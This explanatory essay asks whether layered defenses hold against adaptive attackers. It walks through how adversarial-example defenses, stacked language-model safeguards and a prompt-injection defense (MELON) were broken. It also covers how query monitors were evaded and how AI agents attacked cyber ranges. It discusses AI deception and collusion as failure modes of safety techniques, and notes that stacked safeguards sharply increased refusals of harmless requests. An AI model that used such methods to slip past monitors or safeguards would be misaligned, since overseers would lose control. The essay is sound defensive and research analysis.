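In *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017), He, Wei and colleagues tested whether combining several weak defenses against adversarial examples makes a strong one. They attacked three combinations with full knowledge of every component, using up to 100 images from each data set.

The combination with the best rationale was feature squeezing, by Xu and colleagues. It makes two simplified copies of the incoming picture. One rounds the colours to fewer levels, which removes small changes to many pixels. The other replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, which removes large changes to a few pixels. The system classifies the original and both copies, and rejects the picture if the results differ too much. In its designers' tests against fixed attacks, it distinguished altered pictures from normal ones with 99.74% accuracy.

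To defeat the detector, He and colleagues ran the classifier on both the original and the smoothed picture and searched for one change that pushed both results towards a wrong label. They left the rounding step out of the search because it gives no usable gradient, but they included it when checking each candidate and kept only pictures that the complete detector accepted. The attack succeeded on every picture they tried. On CIFAR-10, the altered pictures had a lower average disagreement score than unaltered ones (0.168 compared with 0.225), so by the detector's measure they were more normal.

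Another combination, by Abbasi and Gagné, had one classifier for all ten digits and 20 specialists, each trained on some of the digits. Its designers assumed that nobody could fool all of them at once. The attack simply added up the classifiers' penalties. It searched for the altered picture x′ that minimized

$$\|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\sum_{j} J(F_j(x'), t)$$

where J is small if classifier Fⱼ gives the attacker's chosen label t, and the sum covers every classifier that can vote for t. The search succeeded on every picture, with a unanimous vote for the wrong digit.

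The last combination joined three detectors that nobody had designed to work together, and rejected a picture if any of them flagged it. Each detector gives a score, which is above zero if it considers the picture adversarial. The attack treated the three as one detector with the score

$$D(x) = \max_j D_j(x)$$

If the largest detector score is below zero, so are the others. At each step, the search therefore tries to lower whichever score is currently highest, while keeping the classifier's label wrong. This attack also always succeeded.

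| Combination | Data | Distortion without a defense | Strongest part alone | Whole combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | MNIST | 1.38 | 3.86 | 4.76 |
| Feature squeezing | CIFAR-10 | 0.214 | 0.945 | 0.601 |
| Generalist and specialists | MNIST | 1.38 | – | 2.50 |
| Three detectors | CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | – | 0.18 |

If the layers multiplied each other's strength, the last column would be far above the others. On MNIST, feature squeezing more than tripled the distortion an attack needed, to the equivalent of changing every pixel by 0.17, but most of that came from rounding alone. On CIFAR-10, the whole combination appears weaker than rounding alone, which makes little sense because a picture that fools the combination normally fools the rounding step too. The 0.945 for rounding probably reflects a poor search, since that attack had no gradient to follow and had to find successes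 by chance. Even 0.601 is only about 0.011 per colour value, a third of the limit that most CIFAR-10 studies allow.

He et al. suspected that the three detectors shared weaknesses, so they built adversarial examples against each detector separately and tested them on the other two.

| Attack built against | Fools Gong's detector | Fools Metzen's detector | Fools Feinman's detector |
|---|---|---|---|
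| Gong's detector | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Metzen's detector | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| Feinman's detector | 21% | 18% | 100% |

Feinman's detector adds almost nothing to either of the others, because attacks that get past them also get past it. The other two detectors share only some weaknesses. The joint attack never failed, even though many attacks on one detector did not work on another, so shared weaknesses explain only part of the result. An attacker who can target all the layers at once does not have to rely on an attack on one layer also defeating the others.

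The study is small, and Nicholas Carlini, one of its authors, had already shown with Wagner that each of the three detectors adds little robustness by itself. A more recent case points the same way. A 2024 defense called Ensemble Everything Everywhere shows a network the same picture at several resolutions and combines the verdicts of several of its inner layers. Under AutoAttack it kept 62% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found that the step that combined the verdicts masked the gradient. They searched with a plain average in its place, tried the results on the real defense, and brought accuracy down to 11% and 14%. (Their first version reported worse figures for the defense, because a bug had let the changes grow to ten times the limit.)

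### Stacks around language models

Attackers have also got past the stacked safeguards that developers put around language models. In *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) attacked one such stack by defeating its filters layer by layer, and reported a 71% success rate.

In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) attacked Vicuna-7B, an older open model with weak safety training, with each of seven safeguards in place alone and then with all seven together. Without safeguards, the attack succeeded 74% of the time. The best single safeguard, a separate model that screens requests and replies, cut this to 3%. All seven together cut it to 2%, but the one-point difference is too small to be meaningful.

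The effect of stacking is clearer with the other six safeguards. The best of them alone let through 65% of attacks, and all six together let through 57%. Multiplying their individual rates would have predicted about 14%. A more careful estimate, which counted only the requests on which all six had failed separately, gave 47%, which was still too low. Much of the overlap in their failures arose because some requests were easy to get past any safeguard and others were hard, as in the example with two kinds of attack.

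Stacking the safeguards also made the model refuse more harmless requests. The unprotected model refused 8% of a set of 100, and the model with all seven safeguards refused 83%. Those refusals included 23 requests that no single safeguard had caused it to refuse, so the layers interfered with one another. The online essay *When is defense in depth unhelpful?* warns that such interactions can also give attackers new openings, and that a complicated system makes it harder to notice a mistake in the argument for its safety. The Vicuna-7B figures come from one old model and one choice of safeguards, but on a second, better protected model, the estimate from separate tests was again too low.

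### Lohn's model

Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, reaches a more favorable view. His subject is cyberattacks. Worms and botnets already make huge numbers of attempts, but they repeat the same technique, so a defense that stops one usually stops them all. AI agents might vary their attacks enough to make each attempt a fresh chance. If an attacker makes N independent attempts on n independent layers, each of which fails with probability p, at least one gets through with probability

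$$L = 1-(1-p^n)^N$$

This is the formula behind the 1% for five layers and a thousand attempts. Ten thousand attempts would raise the figure to nearly 10%, and a sixth layer would bring it back to 1%. For every layer the defender adds, the attacker has to make ten times as many attempts to keep the same chance of success. Even poor layers can be enough if there are many of them. With ten layers that each fail 43% of the time, five attempts have a 0.1% chance of success, and 25 such layers would keep the chance that low for a million attempts.

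An attacker who learns is much more dangerous. Lohn supposes that once an attacker has found a way past a layer, that layer stays open to that attacker. The five layers no longer have to fail at the same time, because the attacker can defeat them one after another. With p = 0.1, each layer takes an average of nine failed attempts before one works, which makes

$$\frac{n(1-p)}{p} = \frac{5 \times 0.9}{0.1} = 45$$

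failed attempts in all, or 50 with the five successful ones. An attacker who learned nothing would need 100,000 attempts on average.

What can still save the defender is that failed attempts attract attention. If the defender spots each one with probability 5%, it goes unseen with probability u = 0.95, and Lohn puts the attacker's chance of getting all the way through unseen at

$$u^{\,n(1-p)/p} = 0.95^{45} \approx 0.10$$

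One attacker therefore succeeds about 10% of the time. If a hundred attackers try separately, at least one almost certainly succeeds.

The formula flatters the defense, because it gives every attacker exactly the average number of failures. Some are lucky. An attacker who needs only 15 failed attempts stays unseen 46% of the time, while one who needs 90 does so only 1% of the time, and the lucky ones pull the average up. Allowing for every possible number of failures gives

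$$\left(\frac{p}{1-(1-p)u}\right)^{n} = \left(\frac{0.1}{0.145}\right)^{5} \approx 0.16$$

The difference between 10% and 16% hardly matters here, but it grows with the number of layers. In Lohn's example, 100,000 attackers face 15 layers that each take an average of 20 attempts to break, with a 5% chance of detection per attempt. He puts the chance that anyone gets through at less than 5%, but the full calculation gives about 99%. At each layer an attacker is about as likely to get caught as to break through, so each layer stops roughly half of those who reach it, and about four or five of the 100,000 get through all 15. Bringing the risk below 5% would take about 22 layers. A modest number of extra layers can still offset an enormous number of attackers, but it takes more layers than Lohn calculates.

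### What rescues the layers

In the model, a defender can add layers, make each one harder to break, or get better at spotting break-in attempts. The table applies the full calculation to the five-layer example.

| Defense | One attacker gets through unseen | At least one of 100 does |
|---|---|---|
| Five layers, p = 0.1, 5% detection | 16% | almost certain |
| Ten layers | 2.4% | 91% |
| Layers twice as hard (p = 0.05) | 3.5% | 97% |
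| 10% detection | 4.0% | 98% |
| All three improvements | 0.002% | 0.2% |

No single improvement is enough against a hundred attackers, but together they are very effective. In a version of the model that counts time instead of attempts, the outcome of any one attack depends on how fast the defender detects it compared with how fast the attacker advances. Lohn notes that defenders can deliberately slow attackers down, for example by requiring human approval for risky actions, limiting file transfers or locking accounts after failed logins.

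Detecting an attacker helps only if the defenders then repair what was broken. Lohn assumes that whenever defenders detect an attacker, they can tell from their logs which layers were broken and they fix all of them, for example by changing passwords and patching software. If they only remove the attacker, the attacker can return and continue from the last broken layer. Over 50 attempts, the defenders would detect the attacker two or three times and still lose.

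The result also depends on attackers not sharing their discoveries. If they did share them, and nobody made repairs, fifty attackers could get through with about one attempt each. Lohn expects attackers to keep their discoveries secret because defenders might listen in and fix the flaws. That is plausible for rival criminals, but less so for many copies of one AI agent working for the same operator. But the model also leaves out a benefit to defenders, which is that repairing a flaw after one attack stops anyone else who had found it from using it.

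Most importantly, the attacker in the model must break each layer separately and in view of the defender. The attackers in the 2017 study searched for a single change that defeated all the parts together, and they worked on a private copy of the whole defense, so no one could see their failures. If the chance of detection falls to zero, every attacker who keeps trying eventually gets through, however many layers there are. Lohn's result and He's are therefore compatible. Layers help much more when an attacker has to test each guess on the real system and risks getting caught.

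### Shared failure modes among AI safety techniques

Dung and Mai ask whether the techniques meant to make AI systems themselves safe fail independently. They give two extreme cases for ten techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. If the failures are independent, the probability that all ten fail is 10⁻¹⁰. If the failures are perfectly correlated, it is 0.1, ten times the risk from a single technique that fails with probability 0.01.

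They compared seven techniques:

- **Human feedback:** people rate a model's answers, and training favors the answers they liked.
- **AI feedback:** another model does the rating, guided by written principles.
- **Weak-to-strong training:** a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model.
- **Debate:** two models argue opposite sides in front of a human judge.
- **Representation engineering:** developers find and alter a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty.
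- **Scientist AI:** developers build a system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals.
- **Iterated amplification:** a person splits hard tasks into easy ones for weaker AI systems, and developers train a stronger system on the combined results.

For each technique, they asked whether seven conditions could make it fail. Developers might not accept its drawbacks. AI capabilities might become extreme or jump suddenly. Models might start faking agreement with human goals early in training. Models might collude with one another. Narrow training, for example on insecure code, might make a model misbehave in general (emergent misalignment). Checking work might be hardly easier than doing it. Good behaviour in training might not carry over to new situations. In the table, "yes" means the technique is vulnerable to that condition.

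| Technique | Cost | Capability jumps | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard to check | Poor carry-over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| AI feedback | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak-to-strong training | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Debate | unclear | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
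| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Scientist AI | yes | unclear | no | unclear | no | no | no |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

The three techniques that need few extra resources and are easy to add to current training share almost all their weaknesses. Everything that can defeat human feedback can also defeat AI feedback, so a developer who combines the two should expect much less protection than multiplying their failure rates would suggest. Debate and representation engineering complement each other better, since poor carry-over is the only weakness marked for both.

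Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and the table is weak evidence. They filled it in by argument, without measuring any failure rates, and two techniques that are vulnerable to the same condition will not necessarily fail on the same occasion. Some entries also contradict the paper's text, where they write that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion.

Their advice to researchers doesn't depend on the individual entries. They would often prioritize a technique with unusual weaknesses over a more reliable one that fails in the same conditions as the rest. This makes sense because a new layer that misses half of all attacks, independently of the existing layers, halves the number that get through. A layer that misses only 10% stops no additional attacks if the existing layers miss only those same attacks.

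## What an attacker needs in order to adapt

The researchers who broke image classifiers had five advantages: they were experts, they knew how each defense worked, they saw the effect of every change they tried, they could try as often as they liked, and they lost nothing when an attempt failed. A real attacker may lack any of these. For example, the layers in Lohn's model do well mainly because attackers risk getting caught each time they try something.

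### Knowledge of the defense

Kerckhoffs's principle is that only a key should need to stay secret. Auguste Kerckhoffs set it out for military ciphers in 1883. Many people have to know a design, so it tends to leak, and replacing it is slow and expensive, whereas anyone can change a key in minutes. Designers who follow the principle don't rely on keeping the design secret, but secrecy may still be worth something because some attackers may not have the design.

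Nasr and colleagues measured how much it helps an attacker to know the design of MELON, one of the twelve defenses they tested, which protects an AI assistant against prompt injection. MELON runs the assistant twice. The first run is normal, and MELON records every action, such as sending an email. In the second run, it replaces the user's request with a harmless one to summarize the material from the first run. If the assistant tries the same action again, the instruction probably came from the material rather than the user, and MELON raises an alarm.

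An automated search that used no knowledge of MELON still succeeded 76% of the time, because it happened to find instructions that the assistant followed only in the first run. Given full knowledge of the design, the search soon found a note that caused this behavior by telling any system summarizing the text to ignore the instructions, and the success rate rose to 95%. Secrecy therefore stopped an extra 19 attacks in every hundred, a small benefit for a defense that depends on it. The comparison covers one defense and one model, and even the uninformed search received feedback on its attempts.

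Hiding data from the attacker may help more than hiding the design. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) discusses a published attack on hospital software that flags suspicious look-ups of patient records. The attacker is a doctor or nurse who opens one record improperly and opens others to make it look routine. With the hospital's full access log for a week, the attacker could hide the improper look-up 77% of the time and the covering look-ups every time. With only part of the log, these rates fell to 70% and 25%, so the software usually flagged the covering look-ups. Even the partial log held about 24,700 requests, far more than the 140 or so a week that a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would know about.

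Secrets also leak. Researchers found a misconfigured server that gave anyone access to private source code and login credentials belonging to Clearview AI, which supplies facial recognition to police. An attacker could have used them to download information about the company's models and then worked on a private copy.

### Feedback on each attempt

A gradient gives the attacker detailed feedback by showing which way to change every pixel at once. A black-box attacker may see only the classifier's confidence in each label, or just the label. Square Attack, a common black-box method, uses the confidence scores. It adds a random square patch of noise to the picture, submits the result, keeps the change if the scores moved in the right direction, and repeats.

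Eykholt and colleagues counted the average number of queries to the model that an attack needed across 100 CIFAR-10 pictures, with a nominal limit of 8/255 on the change to each pixel.

| Network | White-box attack (PGD) | Black-box attack (Square Attack) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 7 | 63 |
| Adversarial training | 21 | 72 |

The query counts are only a rough guide. Every attack eventually succeeded, but in a separate test Square Attack lowered the adversarially trained network's accuracy only from 82.60% to 81.32%. These results are hard to reconcile, and 72 queries is probably far too low an estimate for a robust network. For an ordinary network, an attacker who loses access to the gradient seems to need a few dozen extra queries, which hardly matters if queries are free.

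Defenders sometimes give attackers feedback by accident. Proofpoint, an email security company, included its spam model's scores in the headers of the emails it scanned. Researchers sent it large numbers of emails, collected the scores, and trained a substitute model on them. The substitute let them design emails to get past the real filter without knowing the model's inner workings.

Facebook's spam detection gives attackers much less information. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a stack of layers that combine machine learning with other techniques. The verdict depends on several layers and comes after a delay, so a spammer has trouble telling which change affected it.

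One comparison suggests that feedback can help an attacker more than knowledge of the target. The security company XBOW tested Mythos Preview, an AI model from Anthropic, on finding software vulnerabilities. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that the model did worse without access to the running system than without the source code, even when the vulnerability was entirely in the code.

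Other evidence for the value of feedback is easy to over-read. *Adaptive Adversaries* describes a benchmark in which one language model attacks another in 21 scenarios, sees the replies and adjusts. The attacks succeeded 0–1% of the time on the first turn and 8.3–19.0% of the time over 15 rounds. But 15 independent attempts that each have a 1% chance would succeed at least once with probability

$$1 - 0.99^{15} \approx 0.14$$

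even if the attacker learned nothing. Much of the increase could therefore come from the extra attempts.

Skilled people can also succeed with little feedback. The human testers in Nasr's competition had limited information about the system and limited feedback from it, yet they found 123 working attacks on the filters under the strictest conditions.

### Cheap attempts and the price of failure

Many websites lock an account after a few wrong passwords, but most tests of classifiers let the attacker fail any number of times. Eykholt and colleagues added a monitor that compared each new picture with the last 50 and stopped the attack if it nearly matched one of them, as successive attempts usually do. Their simplest monitor always caught the PGD attack in the second round, so the attacker effectively had one round, or about three queries.

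In that one round, PGD fooled an ordinarily trained network on 35 of 100 pictures and an adversarially trained network on 6. Without the monitor, it eventually fooled both networks on all 100. In this experiment, adversarial training by itself only delayed the attacker, but with the monitor, the delay was enough to stop nearly every attack.

An attacker who suspects monitoring can hide attack queries among ordinary ones. Eykholt and colleagues tried this against Blacklight, a monitor that compares short fingerprints of the pictures it receives. They sent a number of harmless pictures between rounds of the attack. The table shows how many of 100 attacks on the adversarially trained network succeeded.

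| Harmless rounds between attack rounds | White-box attack (PGD) | Black-box attack (Square Attack) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 13 |
| 7 | 14 | 16 |
| 15 | 20 | 19 |
| 35 | 25 | 23 |

When the attacker sent more harmless pictures between attempts, the success rate rose to almost 100%, because the monitor's record no longer included the previous attempt. This makes the attack take longer and use more queries. An attack with 15 rounds and 50 harmless pictures between rounds needs about 700 extra queries. The attacker also has to guess how far back the record goes, and guessing too low sets off the alarm. A defender can respond by keeping longer records or blocking accounts.

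If a monitor keeps a separate record for each user, an attacker can send each query from a different account, so that no account repeats a picture. To detect this, the monitor has to compare queries across all users.

No monitor of this kind can detect attempts on a private copy. In 2018 two fraudsters in China used photographs and a face-animation app to get past a facial recognition system that ran on their own phone. A modified phone let them feed in the images without using the camera, and they could apparently retry without limit. They then issued fake tax invoices through a shell company.

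The number of queries is also a poor measure of how much work an attack takes. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages (fake websites that steal passwords) past black-box detectors, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, but the third-placed team was the first to submit and the winners were the last. Both teams also relied on their own expertise, which a query count doesn't measure. Apruzzese and colleagues looked at 88 papers on machine learning attacks and defenses from four leading security conferences and found that only three gave a cost in dollars. None of the cost estimates included people's time.

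### How real attackers behave

Some researchers think laboratory attackers have too little in common with real ones. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, called most defense papers studies of "abstract, toy games". In the standard game, which they found in well over fifty papers, the attacker receives a random picture and may change it by at most ε. They looked for a real product whose attackers would need to make unnoticeable changes, and did not find a compelling case.

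Real attackers usually have more freedom. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop the video or film a television screen, because viewers only want to watch the fight. A spammer can design an image from scratch. A vandal who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and, unlike a subtle pattern of stickers, works from every angle. A defense that holds within ε stops none of these attacks, so in this respect the laboratory game makes the attacker too weak.

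Gilmer and colleagues also consider which side moves first. In the standard game, the defender publishes a defense, the attacker studies it, and the defender cannot respond. If attackers had to settle on a method first, the defender could collect examples of their attacks and train a detector on them. Several of the detectors that Carlini and Wagner broke might do well in that game. Spam filtering is somewhere in between, because both sides keep adapting.

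Evidence from real attacks mostly shows simple tricks. Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients. They then got data from a security company that uses a deep learning system to detect phishing pages. In July 2022 the system was uncertain about some 9,000 samples, most of them unlike anything in its training data. Eykholt and colleagues report that an analysis of the phishing pages among these samples found methods such as blurring, cropping and misspelling, but none of the published attacks.

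But the sample could easily have missed the most skilled attackers, because it consisted of pages the detector was uncertain about, and an attack that works well makes the detector confident that a page is harmless. Apruzzese's team answers the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)."

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same criticism of research on systems that detect network intrusions. Outsiders cannot see such a system's gradients and normally cannot query it. They also cannot change its inputs freely, because the measurements it uses depend on one another. The paper concludes that most defenses against gradient attacks require a lot of resources and bring little benefit to these systems.

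However, an attacker may not need gradients to adapt. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who makes random changes to a file and keeps whichever works best. A gradient attack is similar but uses gradients to choose the changes. Attackers may also be using simple tricks only because those tricks still work. If a defender blocked the tricks, some attackers would give up and others would look for something better, but we cannot tell from past attacks how many would do each.

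The critics make a good case for imperfect defenses. Apruzzese and colleagues see value in defenses that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, since they are more common. Gilmer and colleagues say that even a fallible malware detector can be useful if the features it checks are hard for attackers to alter. How long such a defense stays useful depends partly on how scarce skilled attackers are.

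### Skill, and AI systems as attackers

Until recently, breaking a new defense took an expert who could read the paper, understand the code and design an attack. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents can do this alone. An agent receives the description and code of a defense against adversarial examples, and has to produce altered pictures that the defended classifier gets wrong. A program scores the attack by measuring the classifier's accuracy on those pictures.

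The benchmark has 51 real implementations from 46 research papers and 24 exercise-style ones from a Google teaching course. The course's creators, including Nicholas Carlini, had rewritten published defenses to be as simple and readable as possible.

| Attacker | Exercise-style defenses broken | Real defenses broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Strongest ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |

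Sonnet 3.5 and Opus 4 were almost equal on the exercises, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many real defenses. The exercises come from the same field, so much of the difficulty of breaking real defenses seems to be due to messy, badly documented research code. In an earlier version of the study, Carlini and colleagues gave agents the paper describing a successful attack, but the agents' success rate did not improve significantly. Those agents apparently struggled more with carrying out an attack than with thinking of one.

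The benchmark can overstate an agent's success, because some of its implementations are simplified or poorly configured, and an attack that breaks one of them may fail against the best version of the defense. The scores are also old. The project's results page, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, lists no model newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, which came out in the first half of 2025. Nobody seems to have published results for 2026 models, so 37% doesn't establish a limit on what AI attackers can do now. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents devised new white-box attack algorithms against language models that outperformed more than 30 published methods.

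To attack a whole computer network, an attacker must follow a plan over many steps. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests this ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practicing attacks. Help Net Security describes two of them in *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* and *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, both from 2026. "The Last Ones" is a 32-step takeover of a corporate network that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. "Cooling Tower" is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

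In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", in three of ten attempts. By May a newer version had completed it in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower" in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also completed "The Last Ones" in three of ten. Mythos Preview's performance kept improving with more computation up to the test's limit of 100 million tokens, and AISI expects it would have improved further beyond that.

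These models had several of the advantages that attackers have in the laboratory. The networks were small, and the models started with access to them. Nobody was defending the networks, and a model lost nothing by setting off an alarm. On a real network, an alarm early in the 32 steps could give defenders time to cut off the attack, so the models could succeed much less often.

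## Does the lesson carry over to society-wide protections?

Many of the AI agents tested on cyber ranges met no defenders, and many of the protections that societies plan to rely on have met no attackers. The history of broken classifiers suggests a reason to worry about that, which rests on four premises:

1. Passing fixed tests was poor evidence that a defense would hold against an attacker who adapted.
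2. The cause was general: the tests did not search the attacks that the defense left open.
3. Most society-wide protections against AI have had no test at all, or only tests against fixed attacks.
4. The people or AI systems they have to stop will adapt.

If all four are true, a society-wide protection that passes a fixed test has earned little trust by doing so.

A search found no published version of the whole argument, so the version here combines claims that different authors make separately. Nicholas Carlini comes closest in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk to AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act as people intend. He told them that his field had written over nine thousand papers in ten years and made very limited progress on one small problem, and that their problem was harder. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*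 (2026) argues that safeguards against AI-enabled hacking rely on assumptions about attackers' resources and skills, and that these assumptions become less reliable as AI agents improve and spread. The safeguards it discusses are mostly controls on a model's training data, outputs and users. Neither source extends its argument from models to society-wide protections such as backups, laws and buildings.

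### What the broken defenses show about tests

The 2018 study is the least open to the objection that researchers attack the defenses they expect to break and publish only when they succeed. Unlike the 2020 and 2025 studies, it did not pick its targets, and it at least partly broke seven of nine defenses. Carlini (2019), in *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples*, counted four more papers from the same conference as out of scope, one more than the original study had excluded. Even if the defenses in all four were sound, over half of the 13 defenses would have failed at least partly.

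The defenses that Carlini and others broke were also a favorable sample, since most had passed review at leading conferences. Researchers post many other defense papers online that have obvious flaws and are never accepted anywhere, as Carlini notes in *Are Adversarial Example Defenses Improving?*

A less obvious problem with counting failures is that the count doesn't show what share of unsound defenses pass a test, which determines how useful the test is. Researchers seldom publish a defense that fails its own tests, so nearly every defense that critics broke had passed some. The count therefore shows only what share of the defenses that passed were unsound.

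Suppose that only 20 of every 1,000 ideas for a defense are sound, and that a test passes 95% of the sound ones and 10% of the unsound ones. Then 19 sound and 98 unsound defenses pass and are published. Critics would later break 84% of the published defenses, even though the test had rejected 90% of the unsound ideas.

The tests themselves provide better evidence. In one 2020 case, using more and larger steps in the attack was enough to lower a defense's accuracy from 48% to 10%. In his talk, Carlini demonstrated an even simpler failure in a defense from a leading security conference. The classifier got 92% of ordinary pictures right. When he ran the designers' own attack on a subset of pictures, accuracy rose to 100%, so the attack was helping the classifier, and almost any defense could pass a test like that. He changed one character in the code to reverse the attack's direction, and accuracy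 fell to 5%.

So the first premise holds, though its best support is how the tests worked rather than how many defenses failed.

### Is the cause general?

CleverHans' *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?* (2017) compared the search for defenses to a game of whack-a-mole, because an attacker who knows that a defense hides the gradient can switch to a transfer attack. This explanation doesn't depend on the inputs being images. A defense can block the one route its tester checks and still leave others open.

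The same fault has turned up in work on newer systems. *Agentic AI Security* (2025), a survey of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser), found that most researchers still test their defenses only against fixed attacks. Nasr and colleagues argue that testing a language-model defense now has more in common with computer security, where experts write attacks by hand for each target, than with earlier research on images. This makes the evidence from classifiers more relevant to the networks that society has to protect.

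Carlini's talk gives a reason to expect worse tests outside image research. With a gradient, a tester can search for a classifier's mistakes automatically. An ordinary compiled program has no gradient, so people have to look for its bugs one by one. Carlini said that researchers know more about testing image classifiers than about anything else in the field, and they still get it wrong. A hospital's emergency plan has no gradient either, which makes it harder to test well. But this doesn't make the plan weaker, and it hinders attackers too.

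Cryptography shows that clever attackers do not defeat every defense. In slides from a talk, Carlini (2022) compared adversarial machine learning, his own field, with symmetric cryptography, in which both sides share a secret key. He wrote that six years were enough for cryptographers to arrive at AES, a widely used cipher that he called "basically perfect". Researchers in adversarial machine learning had been working for longer and were still publishing defenses that undergraduates could break. Cryptographers trust a cipher because skilled people who know its design have spent years trying to break it, a test that most classifier defenses lacked.

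Road safety is a popular example of successful adaptation. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* says that road deaths began to fall around 1970 even though the number of vehicles kept growing, and credits measures such as seat belts, airbags, speed limits and new attitudes to drink-driving. Crashes don't adapt to get around seat belts, so driving a car into the same wall every time is a useful test. Fixed tests mislead when somebody is looking for weaknesses the tests missed and there are many to find. An attacker can change a picture's pixels in countless combinations, but some protections leave far fewer ways around them.

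### What tests have society-wide protections had?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment guided by over 100 experts, calls current efforts to make societies resilient to AI "uneven and largely untested". It sorts measures by whether they help society resist a shock, absorb it, recover from it, or adapt to later ones. Against AI-enabled cyberattacks, for example, an organization can require a second proof of identity at login (resist), divide its network so it can cut off infected parts (absorb), rebuild its systems from offline backups (recover), and report incidents to a body that shares the lessons (adapt).

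The report describes procedures for responding to cyber incidents as relatively mature and software that detects AI-generated content as nascent. It finds little concrete evidence of how well most measures work in an AI context, and its examples come from risks that did not involve AI. A lack of funding may be part of the reason. The UK AI Security Institute has offered grants for safeguarding societal systems worth up to £4 million in total, while private investment in generative AI was $33.9 billion in 2024.

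That finding is about missing evidence, so it supports the "no test at all" half of the premise well but gives less evidence about whether existing tests used fixed attacks. For an untested protection, the conclusion does not depend on the adversarial examples research, because there is no passed test to overrate.

Some assessments of resilience could be mistaken for tests of whether protections work. Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, propose to measure how exposed a country is to AI risks, how well it could cope with a shock and how well it could adapt in the longer term. Their indicators include stockpiles of medical supplies, how quickly organizations install security updates, and the number of cybersecurity professionals, which they suggest estimating from the number of GitHub users. When they tried the framework on Australia, they had no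 standard for adequate resilience, and many of their sources only ranked countries against one another. They call the framework a preliminary input to planning. It can show where a country has no protections in place, but not whether existing protections would work against an attack, since even a large medical stockpile could contain nothing effective against the biological or chemical agent an attacker chooses.

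Older security measures have already faced attackers who adapt. Criminals have spent years trying to get past login checks and destroy backups, and they change their methods when the old ones stop working. This experience wasn't a controlled experiment, and it may not carry over entirely to AI attackers, who could try more things more quickly. It is still better evidence of how well a measure works than a perfect score on a test that uses only last year's attacks.

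### Would the attackers adapt?

Attackers can adapt if they know something about the protection, can see whether an attempt worked, and can fail without losing much. Scammers usually can, because they send thousands of messages, see which ones get replies, and lose almost nothing on the rest.

By contrast, someone trying to order dangerous DNA has good reason not to place test orders to see what gets through. The supplier may ask who the customer is, each order leaves a record, and a refusal could lead to a visit from the police. But an attacker with a copy of the screening software could practice in private.

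AI could make it easier for attackers who now lack the skill to adapt to defenses, and this may happen quickly. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* argues that AI will spread slowly because organizations take time to adopt it. It acknowledges that attackers can do harm without going through that slow process. Hospitals and water companies have to go through it to defend themselves.

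The argument does not apply to harms that have no attacker behind them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also counts unemployment insurance and retraining as resilience measures, in case AI displaces workers. Such programs could be badly designed or too small, but no one plans layoffs to exploit weaknesses in the eligibility rules.

### How much a passed test should change a belief

Suppose we believe, before any test, that a protection is sound with probability p. A sound protection passes the test with probability s, and an unsound one passes with probability u. After a pass, the probability that it is sound is

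$$P(\text{sound} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{p\,s}{p\,s + (1-p)\,u}$$

All the numbers that follow are invented. Of 100 proposed protections, 20 are sound, so p = 0.2. A sound one passes its test 95% of the time, because even good protections sometimes fail by bad luck.

If 80% of unsound protections pass a fixed test, 19 sound and 64 unsound ones pass. Sound protections are then 19 of the 83 that pass, or 23%, which is only three percentage points higher than their share before the test. If only 10% of unsound protections pass an adaptive test, 19 sound and 8 unsound ones pass, and the sound share rises to 70%.

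| Belief before the test | After passing the fixed test | After passing the adaptive test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.70 |
| 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.97 |

More fixed tests help only if they are independent. In this example, about 13 independent fixed tests would match a single adaptive one, but tests that reuse the same list of attacks are far from independent. Adaptive tests can also be weak. If testers adapt so clumsily that half of the unsound protections pass, a pass raises the belief that a protection is sound from 0.20 to only 0.32.

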